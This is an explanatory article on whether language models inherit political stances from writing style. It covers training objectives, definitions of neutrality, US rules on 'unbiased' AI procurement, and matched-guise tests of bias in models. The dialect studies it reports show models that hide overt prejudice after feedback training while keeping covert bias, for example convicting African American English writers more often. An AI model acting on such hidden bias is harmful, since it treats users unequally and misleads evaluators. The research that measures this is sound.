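# Links between writing style and ideology in language models, and whether fine-tuning can remove them

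## How language models come to link writing style with political and moral views

Language models learn to produce text from very large collections of human writing. In those collections, people with different political and moral views use, on average, somewhat different words, grammar and tone, and models learn this association. When a developer later trains a model to write in a particular way, such as politely and in orderly paragraphs, the model may also begin to express the views that tend to accompany that way of writing, even if the developer did not intend it.

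Style is how a writer says something (register, tone, dialect, sentence form, layout), as far as this can vary while the claim stays the same. An ideology is a pattern of political or moral positions that people tend to hold together, and a stance is the position that one answer takes on one question. A model has a link between style and stance if the stance of what it writes depends statistically on the style. The odds ratio measures this link. It is the odds of a stance in one style divided by the odds of the same stance in another, so a value of 1 means there is no link.

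### Predicting a text means guessing at its author

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, produces the base model. The model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to raise the probability of the actual next token, and repeats this over a huge number of tokens. The penalty for each prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The average penalty over all the text is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text.

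A model cannot get its prediction penalty very low with grammar and facts alone. Consider a library notice that reads, "We're so grateful for everyone's patience, and we want to acknowledge that the new hours have landed differently for different members of our community." The notice takes a position only on opening hours, but many American readers would guess that its writer votes Democratic. They would be much less likely to guess that if it read, "New hours start Monday. Complaints go to the front desk, same as always." If the writer later turns to policing or taxes, a guess about their politics is some help in predicting the next sentence.

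In symbols, with *a* standing for a type of author:

P(next token | text so far) = Σₐ P(a | text so far) × P(next token | a, text so far)

Nobody gives the model a list of author types, and the network need not contain one in any tidy form. The formula describes what a good predictor has to do in effect. (Researchers use the word persona for the kind of author or character whose text a model is in effect predicting.)

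An example with invented numbers shows how this produces a link. Suppose half the authors in a collection lean left and half lean right, and the style of the first notice is three times as common in the left-leaning half. After the first notice, a good predictor should put the chance of a left-leaning author at 75%. If 80% of left-leaning authors and 20% of right-leaning ones favor some policy, the chance that the text goes on to favor it is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65. If the style of the second notice is three times as common in the right-leaning half, the chance for that text is 0.35. The odds are about 1.86 and 0.54, and the odds ratio is about 3.4. A model that gave both texts the same probability would predict less accurately, so models learn the link in pretraining.

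### How strong the association is in human writing

The size of the real odds ratio depends on how strongly style and ideology are correlated among people. Research in psychology and linguistics has found that any single feature of style is only weakly correlated with ideology.

People's political views can correlate with their choice between two grammatical forms, even when that choice barely changes the claim. Cichocka, Bilewicz and colleagues (2016), in *On the Grammar of Politics*, asked 189 Polish students to finish ten sentences about people with either a noun or another part of speech, for instance "is an optimist" or "is optimistic". Social conservatives chose nouns more often, with a correlation of 0.16. In Lebanon, where the test had three Arabic sentences and a much smaller sample, the correlation was 0.29. Economic conservatism did not correlate with noun choice in either country.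 The researchers suggest that nouns make things sound stable and definite, which suits people with a strong need for structure. In the Polish study, however, self-described conservatism correlated with choosing nouns over adjectives (0.21) but not over verbs (0.02).

In a third study, the researchers counted parts of speech in 101 major speeches by American presidents. Nouns made up 26% of the words in Republican speeches and 25% in Democratic ones, a difference of half a standard deviation across speeches. If noun shares follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Republican speech has a higher share of nouns than a randomly chosen Democratic one about 64% of the time.

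Language Log's *Political nouniness* checked the result on radio addresses by George W. Bush from 2008 and Barack Obama from 2010, and found a wider gap, with 26.6% nouns for Bush and 22.8% for Obama. But more than half of that gap came from proper nouns, which depend at least as much on a president's topic as on his style. The gap may also reflect the two men's individual habits rather than their politics. Language Log also noted that political orientation accounted for only about 3% of the variation in the Polish sample of the sentence-completion tests and 10% in the Lebanese one.

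In *Non-lexical Features Encode Political Affiliation on Twitter*, Tatman, Stewart and colleagues also found robust differences in capitalization and punctuation between left- and right-leaning communities, though not enough to build an accurate classifier. Human readers notice some political differences in style too. In a Carnegie Mellon experiment described in *The Politics of Synonyms* (Kish, 2021), people guessing a speaker's party from word choice did better with language associated with Republicans than with language associated with Democrats.

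A classifier that uses all of an author's words predicts ideology better than any single feature does, but how much better depends heavily on who is tested. In *Beyond Binary Labels*, Preoţiuc-Pietro, Liu and colleagues (2017) surveyed 3,938 American Twitter users, asked them to place themselves on a seven-point scale from very conservative to very liberal, and collected up to 3,200 tweets from each. The analysis excludes 399 people who answered "apathetic" or "other". They scored their classifiers by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random liberal as more liberal than a random conservative, where chance is 0.5. Using clusters of related words, the classifier reached 0.785 when separating very conservative from very liberal users, but only 0.581 when separating moderate conservatives from moderate liberals. Earlier researchers had reported accuracies of up to 94.9%. Preoţiuc-Pietro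 and colleagues attribute those results to the selection of users who followed several politicians of one party or publicly stated their party, since such people write about politics far more than others do.

The same data allow a rough separation of subject matter from style. A cluster of religious words such as "god", "pray" and "blessed", which mostly reflects topic, was the strongest marker of very conservative users, with a correlation of 0.249 after controls for age and gender. Adverbs, conjunctions and words of comparison, which are closer to style, were markers of very liberal users, with correlations of roughly 0.14 to 0.16. With all types of features combined, predicted and self-reported leaning correlated at 0.369, so the text accounted for about 14% of the variation in users' self-reported leaning.

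Language models can guess a person's political alignment from their writing without special training. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on comments by 1,992 Reddit users. They labeled each user Republican or Democratic by their activity in two partisan forums, then excluded comments from those forums from the test. They scored the guesses with F1, an accuracy measure on which random guessing gets 0.5 here. GPT-4o scored 0.606 when given a user's comments from one forum on a general topic, and 0.799 when the researchers pooled its most confident guesses about each user. On the debating site Debate.org, the pooled score for general topics was 0.685.

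The 0.799 figure again reflects both style and topic, so it does not measure the link between style alone and party. Words associated with confident guesses included "Tesla" and "Taylor Swift", but also "abortion" (which the site's users had filed under health) and "climate" (under science). However, the guesses remained well above chance after Lee and colleagues applied a stricter filter for political content.

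The jump from 0.606 to 0.799 shows why weak cues matter. Suppose each of ten features of a text is only 1.2 times as common among left-leaning authors as among right-leaning ones. If the features were independent, all ten together would be 1.2¹⁰, or about six, times as common among left-leaning authors. Features overlap in practice, so the true ratio would be lower. But a developer who asks for a house style asks for many features at once, and a model can respond to all of them. The cues may not hold everywhere, because classifiers of this kind often transfer poorly from one domain to another, as Holmes, Cribbin and Ferenczi point out in *Style over substance*.

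### What happens after pretraining

A base model continues documents. Given a question, it may answer it or add more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. Fine-tuning is all the later training that turns the base model into something people can use, and developers impose a style during this training.

In supervised fine-tuning, the simplest form of fine-tuning, developers collect example answers, written by people or by another model, and train the model to reproduce them. The procedure is the same as in pretraining, with a penalty of −log p on each token of the example answer, where p is the probability the model gave that token. If the examples are courteous, organized and carefully hedged, the model becomes more likely to write that way.

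Writing good examples is expensive, and judging two answers is easier than composing one. So developers also show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. From these comparisons they train a reward model, a second network that gives each answer *y* to a question *x* a score r(x, y). The usual assumption is that the probability of a person preferring answer *y* to answer *z* is

σ(r(x, y) − r(x, z)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

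A one-point lead then means that people prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time. People judge whole answers, so a single score combines accuracy, tone, layout and any opinions the answer contains.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Left to run freely, this tends to find strange text that scores well and reads badly. Developers therefore usually add a KL penalty, which charges the model for moving away from the base model's probabilities. With π for the model in training and π₀ for the base model, the goal is to maximize

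average of r(x, y) − λ × average of log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)],

where both averages run over answers the model itself writes. An answer that has become twice as likely as before contributes log 2 to the second average. The number λ sets the price: a large λ keeps the model close to where it started. (In practice π₀ is often the model after supervised fine-tuning, which is itself a modified base model.) The best possible solution has a simple form:

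π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each answer keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that depends on its score.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, uses this formula to avoid training a separate reward model. Solving it for the score gives r(x, y) = λ log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] plus a term that is the same for every answer to the question. That term cancels in the difference between two answers' scores, so a developer can put the expression into the preference formula and train on the comparisons directly. For each pair, the algorithm raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against π₀. The model does not have to write answers during training.

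Developers often run these stages in sequence. The openly documented model Olmo 3 went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* tested its values along the way and found shifts that may not have been intended. For example, the model became less safe after DPO. So training data can change a model's values when its designers meant to do something else. That result concerns values in general and does not identify style as the cause.

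Fine-tuning also has to change tendencies learned in a much larger stage of training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) points out that pretraining usually accounts for most of the computation and most of the text a model sees, and cites evidence that models drift back toward tendencies from pretraining when they are trained further. It concludes that tendencies acquired early may be hard to overwrite.

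### The educated-writer conjecture

Chat models tend to lean left when people ask them general political questions. The newsletter Capital Gains describes a Washington Post analysis in which every model showed this tendency. One explanation is that human text associates certain writing styles with political views, and chat models are later trained to write in a particular style.

In a 2025 online discussion, one participant suggested that a model that learns to write like an educated person also picks up left-leaning views, because educated people on the internet tend to lean left. The participant called this plausible but offered no evidence for it. The discussion was about an experiment in which language models screened résumés, and any bias they showed was against white and male candidates. A reply added that education is probably not the only trait involved, and that training a model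 to be harmless may have the same effect, since the traits it promotes also go with left-leaning content online.

In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado had considered the related hypothesis that a political lean from the pretraining text might appear only after fine-tuning, even if the fine-tuning is politically neutral. He could neither support nor reject it because base models gave so many incoherent answers to political questions.

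Another participant in the hiring discussion thought the mechanism was real but too weak to explain the whole lean. They argued that a model that wrote like the average eager-to-explain PhD holder would lean Democratic when pressed, but less than chat models do, and that a user could talk it into some right-wing positions fairly easily. They attributed the chat models' larger and more stubborn lean to training against saying anything that might cause a scandal. Their evidence was Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, which writes about as competently as its rivals but did not show the same discrimination in comparable tests. Grok would be a good test case if xAI had left its politics alone, but Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* identifies it as the only chatbot that changed noticeably as politics in Washington shifted.

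The objection about size is harder to dismiss. The human studies show weak associations for single features and moderate ones for whole bodies of text, and topic accounts for much of the moderate associations. A modest inherited lean would fit these findings, but a very large one would require many features of style to add up, or a second cause. If the conjecture is right, fine-tuning on text with no political content should shift a model's stances in a direction that depends on the text's style. This prediction distinguishes the conjecture from an explanation based on deliberate political training.

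If the conjecture is even partly right, a developer who trains an assistant to sound courteous and educated may also give it the political and moral views linked to that style. The KL penalty may make this harder to avoid, because it penalizes every departure from the base model, including those that would break the link. Brookings holds that the way developers train these models makes it impossible to eliminate political bias entirely, but that claim covers bias from every source. Whether a fine-tuning objective can keep the style and drop the views is a narrower question, and both mathematical and experimental results bear on it.

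## Deciding which links should go and what their absence would mean

A developer who wants to remove a link has to say how the model should behave without it. Style can enter in three places, and a model can behave well in one and badly in another.

One link is between the user's writing style and the model's political answers. If a model supports rent control when asked "Could you assess the merits of rent control?" but opposes it when asked "is rent control any good or what", people get different answers depending on how formally they write. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) use the term "uniform neutrality" for giving consistent answers whoever asks. They point out that it conflicts with personalization, since a user who wants a candidate recommended needs an answer that depends on who they are. Some developers may even want the model to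 mirror each user's leanings, in which case a link to the user's style is partly intended.

Users and companies also ask the model to write in a certain style. Someone who asks for a formal answer is normally asking only for a change in register.

Finally, the style on which the developer trained the model could itself cause a political lean. Suppose a model with a single house style takes the left-leaning side 70% of the time, however the user writes. It treats all users alike, but the lean could still have come from the house style. Because the model answers everyone in that style, the developer can't compare its answers across styles. To test for the link, the developer would need another copy of the model, trained on the same content in a different style.

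### Three conditions that are easy to confuse

As an invented example, suppose a base model answers contested political questions, half of them formally and half informally, and takes the left-leaning side in 70% of its formal answers and 45% of its informal ones. The odds of a left-leaning answer are 0.70/0.30 = 2.33 among formal answers and 0.45/0.55 = 0.82 among informal ones, so the odds ratio is 2.85. The ratio is the same when calculated from the odds that an answer is formal, which are 70 to 45 for left-leaning answers and 30 to 55 for right-leaning ones.

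A developer who wants this model to be "unbiased" could mean any of the following:

- Overall balance: half of all answers lean left and half lean right.
- Equal shares: the share of left-leaning answers is the same in every style, so the odds ratio is 1.
- Style invariance: on any given question, changing only the style of the request leaves the stance as it was.

Overall balance and equal shares are independent of each other, as four possible models show:

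| Model | Formal answers leaning left | Informal answers leaning left | All answers leaning left | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 70% | 45% | 57.5% | 2.85 |
| Overall balance only | 62.8% | 37.2% | 50% | 2.85 |
| Equal shares only | 57.5% | 57.5% | 57.5% | 1 |
| Both | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1 |

Even a model that meets both conditions can fail style invariance. Suppose its formal answers favor gun control and oppose rent control, and its informal answers do the reverse. Half of its answers in each style lean left, but its position on both issues reverses when the style changes.

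Conversely, a tally of all conversations can show a link between style and ideology even when style has no effect on the model's position on any topic. For example, a model might always take the left-leaning side on health care and the right-leaning side on taxes. If 70% of formal requests and 45% of informal ones are about health care, and the rest are about taxes, the odds ratio for left-leaning answers in formal versus informal conversations will be 2.85.

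Chat models usually pick their words partly at random, so two runs of the same request can take different stances. For these models, style invariance has to mean that each stance keeps the same probability when the style changes.

### Why the right condition depends on what causes what

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, gave invariance of this kind an exact form. They studied predictors that read a text X and guess a label Y. Let Z be something that should not affect the guess, and let X(z) be the text as it would have been if Z had taken the value z and all else had stayed the same. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

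f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for every two values z and z′.

Ordinary data never contain both X(z) and X(z′), because the author wrote only one of them. Veitch and colleagues therefore worked out which patterns an invariant predictor must show in ordinary data. These patterns depend on the direction of causation.

Suppose the label is the number of "helpful" votes on a product review, which the text causes, and the predictor should ignore whether the review is positive. Book reviewers may be more cheerful than clothing reviewers, and book buyers may also vote more often, so positive reviews and high vote counts are correlated without one causing the other. An invariant predictor must then give the same distribution of predictions to positive and negative reviews. This is the equal-shares condition, which researchers on algorithmic fairness call demographic parity.

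Suppose the label is a film review's star rating, and the predictor should ignore the film's genre. Here the label causes the text, since reviewers write what they think of the film. Fans of romantic comedies may rate films more generously than fans of horror, so average predictions can properly differ between genres. An invariant predictor has to treat genres alike only among reviews with the same true rating, a condition called equalized odds.

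The two conditions are generally incompatible. Veitch and colleagues warn that enforcing the wrong one may fail to produce invariance or discard more information than necessary. In *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, Anthis and Veitch (2023) later found settings that call for another condition, calibration, under which a given score means the same thing in every group.

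For a chat model, the condition should depend on the task. When the model has to work out a politician's position from a speech, the position helps cause the text. If formal speakers do lean left more often, the model's answers should be allowed to reflect that, as long as it reads formal and informal speakers alike when they hold the same position. When the model gives its own view on a question of values, there is no true label for style to correlate with, so equal shares is the natural requirement. The questions must be the same in both styles, or a model like the one with fixed views on health care and taxes will fail just because the questions differ.

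A model can pass the right test and still not be invariant, as the model that flips on gun control and rent control shows. Veitch and colleagues regard this gap as a fundamental limit of observational data. Developers of chat models are better placed because they can send the same question in two styles and compare the answers. No test can settle which dependences are objectionable, and Veitch and colleagues leave that judgment to the analyst, who has to make it for each use.

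### Links that resist separation and links worth keeping

Republicans tend to call the federal tax on inheritances the "death tax", and Democrats tend to call it the "estate tax". Swapping the names doesn't change what a sentence claims about the tax, so the choice is a matter of style, but it also signals which side the writer is on.

In *Are "Undocumented Workers" the Same as "Illegal Aliens"?*, Webson, Chen and colleagues (2020) tried to separate what such words refer to from their partisan connotations. They trained a network to split word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent each word by the words that appear near it, into a part for reference and a part for connotation. They tested it on words including some for which one party accounted for more than 70% of the uses in Congress. In the original vectors, an average of 76% of such a word's ten nearest neighbors belonged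 to the same party as the word. In the reference part, the figure was 65% when the network was trained with labels for the bill under debate, 59% with labels for the policy topic, and 71% without labels for reference. These vectors are much simpler than a current language model, but the result suggests that separation can be partial even when researchers train a network specifically to achieve it.

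Calling the estate tax a "death tax" may do little to persuade people. Good Authority's *public relations and the death tax* describes a 2002 survey experiment in which 72% of respondents favored repealing the "estate tax" and 75% favored repealing the "death tax". So a developer who worries mainly about persuasion could perhaps treat the two names as style and let them vary, but one who worries about the model sounding partisan would have to treat them as part of the stance. Both choices have drawbacks. For example, a model that had to write like a conservative radio host while keeping a left-leaning stance might call the tax a "death tax" while defending it.

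Other links are worth keeping because a model needs them to understand people. A translator has to know what "death tax" implies to find a phrase with a similar slant in another language. A novelist who asks for dialogue between a union organizer and a factory owner wants the two to differ in both vocabulary and opinion. The same knowledge can do harm in a search system. Webson and colleagues point out that a system built on entangled vectors could answer a query for "taxpayer-funded healthcare" with articles about "totalitarian" as readily as with ones about "affordable healthcare". A sensible target would be to remove the link from the positions the model takes as its own and keep its knowledge of how people write.

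Some stances also depend on facts. Fisher and colleagues note that the quality of information may differ between political viewpoints, so a model that gives every side equal room may have to include misinformation. Overall balance is a poor target for such questions, but equal shares remains reasonable. A model that attributes recent global warming to human activity in every formal answer and every informal one has no link on that question. (The odds ratio itself is undefined there, because both odds involve division by zero.)

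### Whether a neutral model is possible

Fisher and colleagues argue that nobody can build a fully neutral model. Moderate views are a political position too, so the middle of the spectrum is not neutral. Declining to take a position tends to favor whichever side is already stronger, and the ideal of neutrality rests on values such as tolerance and civility. Success is also hard to judge, because the consequences of an answer are uncertain and outsiders cannot fully know a developer's intent. In addition, people with biases write the training text and rate the answers, and a model that is neutral on average can still give a biased answer.

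Most of these arguments are weaker against the narrower aim of removing a link. The odds ratio compares a model's answers in one style with its answers in the other, so no one has to locate the political center. The model in the table with 57.5% left-leaning answers in both styles has an odds ratio of 1, which means it has no link by this measure, even if it is not neutral. It is still difficult to decide which words count as stance.

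Fisher and colleagues still recommend aiming for neutrality, which they treat as a matter of degree, following the philosopher Joseph Raz. They propose eight ways to approximate it, including refusing to answer, presenting all reasonable viewpoints and disclosing the model's leanings. They also tested existing models on some of these. By their count, OpenAI's GPT-4o presented several viewpoints on 99.3% of political opinion questions, while the Chinese model R1 took a side on about 21%. These figures are rough, because GPT-4o also did the labeling and agreement in a small human check was only 75%.

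A more ambitious reply is that people who disagree about politics can agree on what a good answer looks like. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) consider only answers for which no alternative would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's, and define the neutral answer as the one among these with the smallest gap in approval between the sides. They asked 7,434 Americans to rate answers on 20 issues, and on every issue at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. Answers that gave each side a short paragraph did best, averaging 0.68 with people on the conservative side of an issue and 0.69 with those on the liberal side. GPT 5.4's default answers averaged 0.60 and 0.72, respectively.

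The scores run from 0 to 1, with 0.5 for a neutral rating and 0.75 for "agree", so 0.60 is only mild approval. On abortion, conservatives' approval fell by 26% when they read a balanced answer instead of one that took their side. Stray and colleagues limited the study to questions of values, such as whether to tax carbon, and excluded purely factual disputes. Default answers scored lower when the user's prompt was emotionally or politically charged, so a developer should not test a target only on calm questions. Participants' ratings of approval, fairness and bias rose and fell together, which makes it hard to tell whether people liked an answer's politics or its tone. A developer who trained only for approval could raise the score by making the model more polite, without removing the link between style and ideology.

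An approximate target may be enough for training if people can apply it consistently. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) rejects a single neutrality score in favor of a flowchart that senior experts agreed on. The flowchart sorts prompts by type, applies editorial rules to each type, and ends in a yes-or-no verdict of "approximate neutrality". *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) used language models as judges and gave them eight criteria based on Wikipedia's policy, such as separating facts from opinions and keeping an even tone. Removing these criteria from the instructions hardly changed the results. This may mean that the models already share a similar idea of neutrality, or that the written definition had little influence on them.

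*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes an attempt to train toward such a target. The researchers wrote 3,240 pairs of political prompts and generated answers from four editorial perspectives, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. They then trained a small Llama model on the answers and labels for their perspectives. They hypothesized that the label "UNBIASED" would later produce more even-handed answers than training without labels or with shuffled ones. The design requires a usable measure of even-handedness but not a complete theory of neutrality.

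### How the US government defines "unbiased" AI

Federal purchasing rules in the United States require neutrality without saying how to measure it. They are based on *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order President Trump signed in July 2025. The order directs agencies to buy only language models developed under two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires truthful answers to factual questions and openness about uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires nonpartisan tools that "do not manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless the user prompted those judgments or can readily see them.

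It is unclear whether the ban on intentional encoding covers a link between style and stance. If a model picked up a link with an odds ratio of 2.85 from its pretraining text, nobody intended it, so the ban would not seem to apply. It is also unclear whether a user who asks for a formal tone has "prompted" a left-leaning answer.

The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) followed in December. It repeats the definition without "such as DEI" and sets no numerical threshold. Vendors must supply documents such as a usage policy and a model description, and give users a way to report violations. Agencies may also ask for the results of vendors' own bias tests, such as tests that use pairs of prompts on political topics. Pairs that differed only in style could reveal a link, but the memo does not call for them.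 Hickok (2026) criticized the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

*ConsistencyAI* (2025) measures whether a model gives the same facts to users from different demographic groups. This proxy could catch some effects of who is asking. It would miss a model that gives everyone the same facts but leans left whenever it writes formally.

The order still bound agencies in October 2026, but they applied it in different ways. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, issued a contract clause that took full effect on October 19. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles" and no longer bans "partisan or ideological judgments". It calls for "reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity, but lets the government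 test models for "unsolicited ideological content". In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’*, the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman saw the changes as a sign that the original requirement was unworkable. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people.

The Pentagon kept closer to the original wording. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes an October 20 memo that makes compliance mandatory and provides template language for contracts. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*, contractors have 15 business days to respond to a written notice about an output that appears to break the rules. If the notice concerned a model that leans left only in formal prose, neither the executive order nor the budget office's memo would give the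 Pentagon and the contractor a test for deciding whether the model had broken the rules.

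## Measuring the link in a model

The matched-guise test, which sociolinguists have used with human listeners since 1960, is one way to test a model for a link between style and stance. People hear the same passage in two accents or languages and rate each speaker. The content is identical, so a difference in the ratings reflects the listeners' attitudes toward people who speak that way.

### The matched-guise test

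Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues adapted the test to language models in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024). They started with 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a Standard American English translation. One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation began "I am so happy".

They put each version into a prompt such as "a person who says [tweet] tends to be" and recorded the probability that the model gave to various adjectives as the next word. The prompts never mentioned race. For each adjective *x*, they calculated a score:

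q(x) = average over all pairs of log[P(x | African American version) / P(x | Standard American version)]

A positive score means the model associates the adjective more with African American English. If q is 0.18, the adjective is typically about 20% more likely after the African American version, since e^0.18 is about 1.2. Small changes in a prompt can shift these probabilities unpredictably, so the researchers averaged over several wordings. They also ran the test on unpaired tweets, which can differ in topic as well as dialect, and got similar results overall.

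A developer looking for a political link could use formal and informal versions of a text instead of two dialects, and stances instead of adjectives. The score q is close to the logarithm of the odds ratio when the probabilities are small, as they are for a single adjective. The two measures differ for common stances: with the shares of 70% and 45% from the earlier example, the ratio of probabilities is 1.56 and the odds ratio is 2.85.

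Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 model versions, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The adjectives the models associated most strongly with African American English were more negative than any human stereotypes of African Americans previously recorded in experiments. In mock trials, the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant that was unrelated to any crime. The models convicted 68.7% of defendants who wrote in African American English and 62.1% of those who wrote in Standard American English. In mock murder cases, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of the first group and 22.8% of the second.

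When prompts named African Americans outright, the models gave much more positive adjectives. To see how training on human feedback affects overt and covert prejudice, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with its successor GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained this way. They rated the top five adjectives on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). The overt rating rose from 0.22 to 1.05, while the covert rating went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that could be due to chance. Their explanation is that developers know about overt racism and train against it, but the usual human-feedback data contain no examples that teach a model to treat the two dialects equally.

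A political link could survive training in the same way. A model might learn to say that a person's tone reveals nothing about their politics and still express left-leaning views whenever it writes formally, so asking the model about the link is a poor test of whether it exists.

### What later dialect studies found

GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are old models and only one pair. In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled comparison by training models themselves and testing them before and after. They trained Llama 3 8B with three preference methods, including DPO, and Mistral with DPO alone. The overall pattern of covert associations barely changed, while overt associations moved more easily. Supervised fine-tuning before DPO made Llama's covert associations harder to change. DPO changed the scores for personality traits by an average of 0.05 after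 supervised fine-tuning, compared with 0.18 without it.

Llama 3, however, associated African American English with both very negative and very positive traits, and Standard American English with neutral ones. Averaging over all traits could have hidden this pattern.

Newer studies' results on overt bias differ from those of Hofmann and colleagues. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked three models to rate the same 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits. Bias against African American English was generally at least as large when the prompt named the dialect as when it didn't. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) reports a similar result. In one of its tasks, bias differed significantly between naming a dialect and using it in 44 of 60 comparisons, and naming it produced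 more bias in 70% of those 44. These results don't directly contradict the earlier one, because Hofmann and colleagues named a race in their overt test and the newer studies named a dialect. Developers may have trained models to be careful about race but not about the names of dialects.

The measured gap also depends on whether the model rates the two versions of a tweet separately or together. When Kondapally and colleagues put both versions in one prompt, the gaps generally grew, by an average of 52% for DeepSeek-V3. They then fine-tuned a small Llama model to give both versions the same ratings. This reduced the gap for about half of the traits when the model rated tweets separately, but the results were inconsistent when it saw them side by side. A developer who tests only one format could therefore conclude that training has removed a link that persists in another.

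Matched-guise scores also contain a good deal of noise. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested how ten open-weight models judged potential tenants, neighbors and roommates. Relative to Standard American English, the average score for negative adjectives was 0.15 for African American English and 0.12 for Nigerian Pidgin, but −0.17 for Nigerian Standard English, the prestigious variety. As a control, they replaced the dialect difference with a trivial one, such as whether a person likes red or blue. Dialect shifted the scores only modestly more than these trivial differences did.

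Part of the effect may come from the models' unfamiliarity with the text. In the roommate test, Nigerian Pidgin made both "loud" and "quiet" more likely, which is hard to explain with a coherent stereotype. Varieties that were harder for the models to predict also had more negative scores, with a correlation of 0.92, but this is based on only four varieties. A political version of the test needs the same safeguards. The developer should compare the effect of style with that of a trivial change, and check that "support" becomes less likely when "oppose" becomes more likely.

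### Whether a user's style changes the answers

The dialect studies in effect measure a model's assessment of a writer, but its responses to that writer matter more for political neutrality.

Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, added the same yes-or-no questions to the end of about 8,000 real conversations between people and chatbots. Some of the questions were factual ones on politically charged topics, such as whether climate change is making extreme weather more frequent. Llama 3 and Qwen3 gave more conservative answers after conversations with older users, and more liberal ones after conversations with women than with men. Both models also gave more conservative answers to Black users than to white users, though most of the Black participants came from Africa, so the difference may partly reflect geography.

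These shifts can't be attributed to style alone. Many of the conversations were about values or controversial subjects, and some users may have stated their age or religion. Kearney and colleagues controlled for the type of conversation but not for what people said in it.

*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) controlled content much more tightly, though on a subject outside politics. Two language models, instructed to preserve every fact, rewrote consumers' complaints about financial companies in 36 styles that varied with the supposed writer's age, education, location and social status. Three AI systems then decided whether each complainant should get money, some other remedy or nothing. On the 1,000 complaints set aside for the final test, the rate of monetary remedies differed by at most half a percentage point between older and younger, more and less educated, or higher- and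 lower-status styles.

Individual decisions were less stable. Two versions of the same complaint received different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time, depending on the system. For the one system that reported probabilities, the writer's supposed background explained only about 1.6% of the variation among versions of a complaint. Most of the rest came from which model rewrote the complaint, the particular paraphrase, the order of the options and random noise.

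A developer who compares one formal version of a question with one informal version could easily mistake this kind of noise for a link. Testing several paraphrases in each style would show how much the answer varies when the style stays the same. The rewrites also need checking, since one outside model flagged 3.3% of Priest's rewrites as changing a fact that mattered, and another flagged 11.7%. Priest also confirmed that the systems responded to relevant facts. Changing these facts, such as by adding a documented bank error, affected decisions at least 49 times as much as style did.

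Users can also affect answers by asking for a certain kind of text. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) had five models make the same choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no such task. The choices implied exchange rates between outcomes, such as how many lives in one region equal one in another, and these rates shifted by a median factor of 2.47. In a related test with rankings of countries, the kind of text mattered far more than paraphrasing or random sampling.

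News articles and Reddit posts differ in audience and purpose as well as style, so this is weak evidence about style itself. But it does show a problem with measuring a model only through bare questions. Without a writing task, all five models favored richer countries more than they did on average across the five conditions, so the bare question was not a neutral baseline.

### Ways to measure stance

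Researchers often measure a model's politics with the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 statements. The respondent agrees or disagrees with each one, and the site returns an economic and a social score between −10 and 10. The test takes little effort to run and needs no judge to grade the answers, but its scores depend on details that should not matter.

In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) gave the test to four small chat models with ten wordings of the instructions. The wording significantly affected the economic scores, and on a similar questionnaire it affected every score. They then fine-tuned each model separately on each of eight datasets, four political and four neutral. With the same instructions and settings, the models changed between 27% and 60% of their answers after fine-tuning, including changes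 from "strongly agree" to "agree". Neutral text had about as much effect as political text. Llama changed 48% of its answers after training on mathematical reasoning and 46% after training on questions about Canadian politics.

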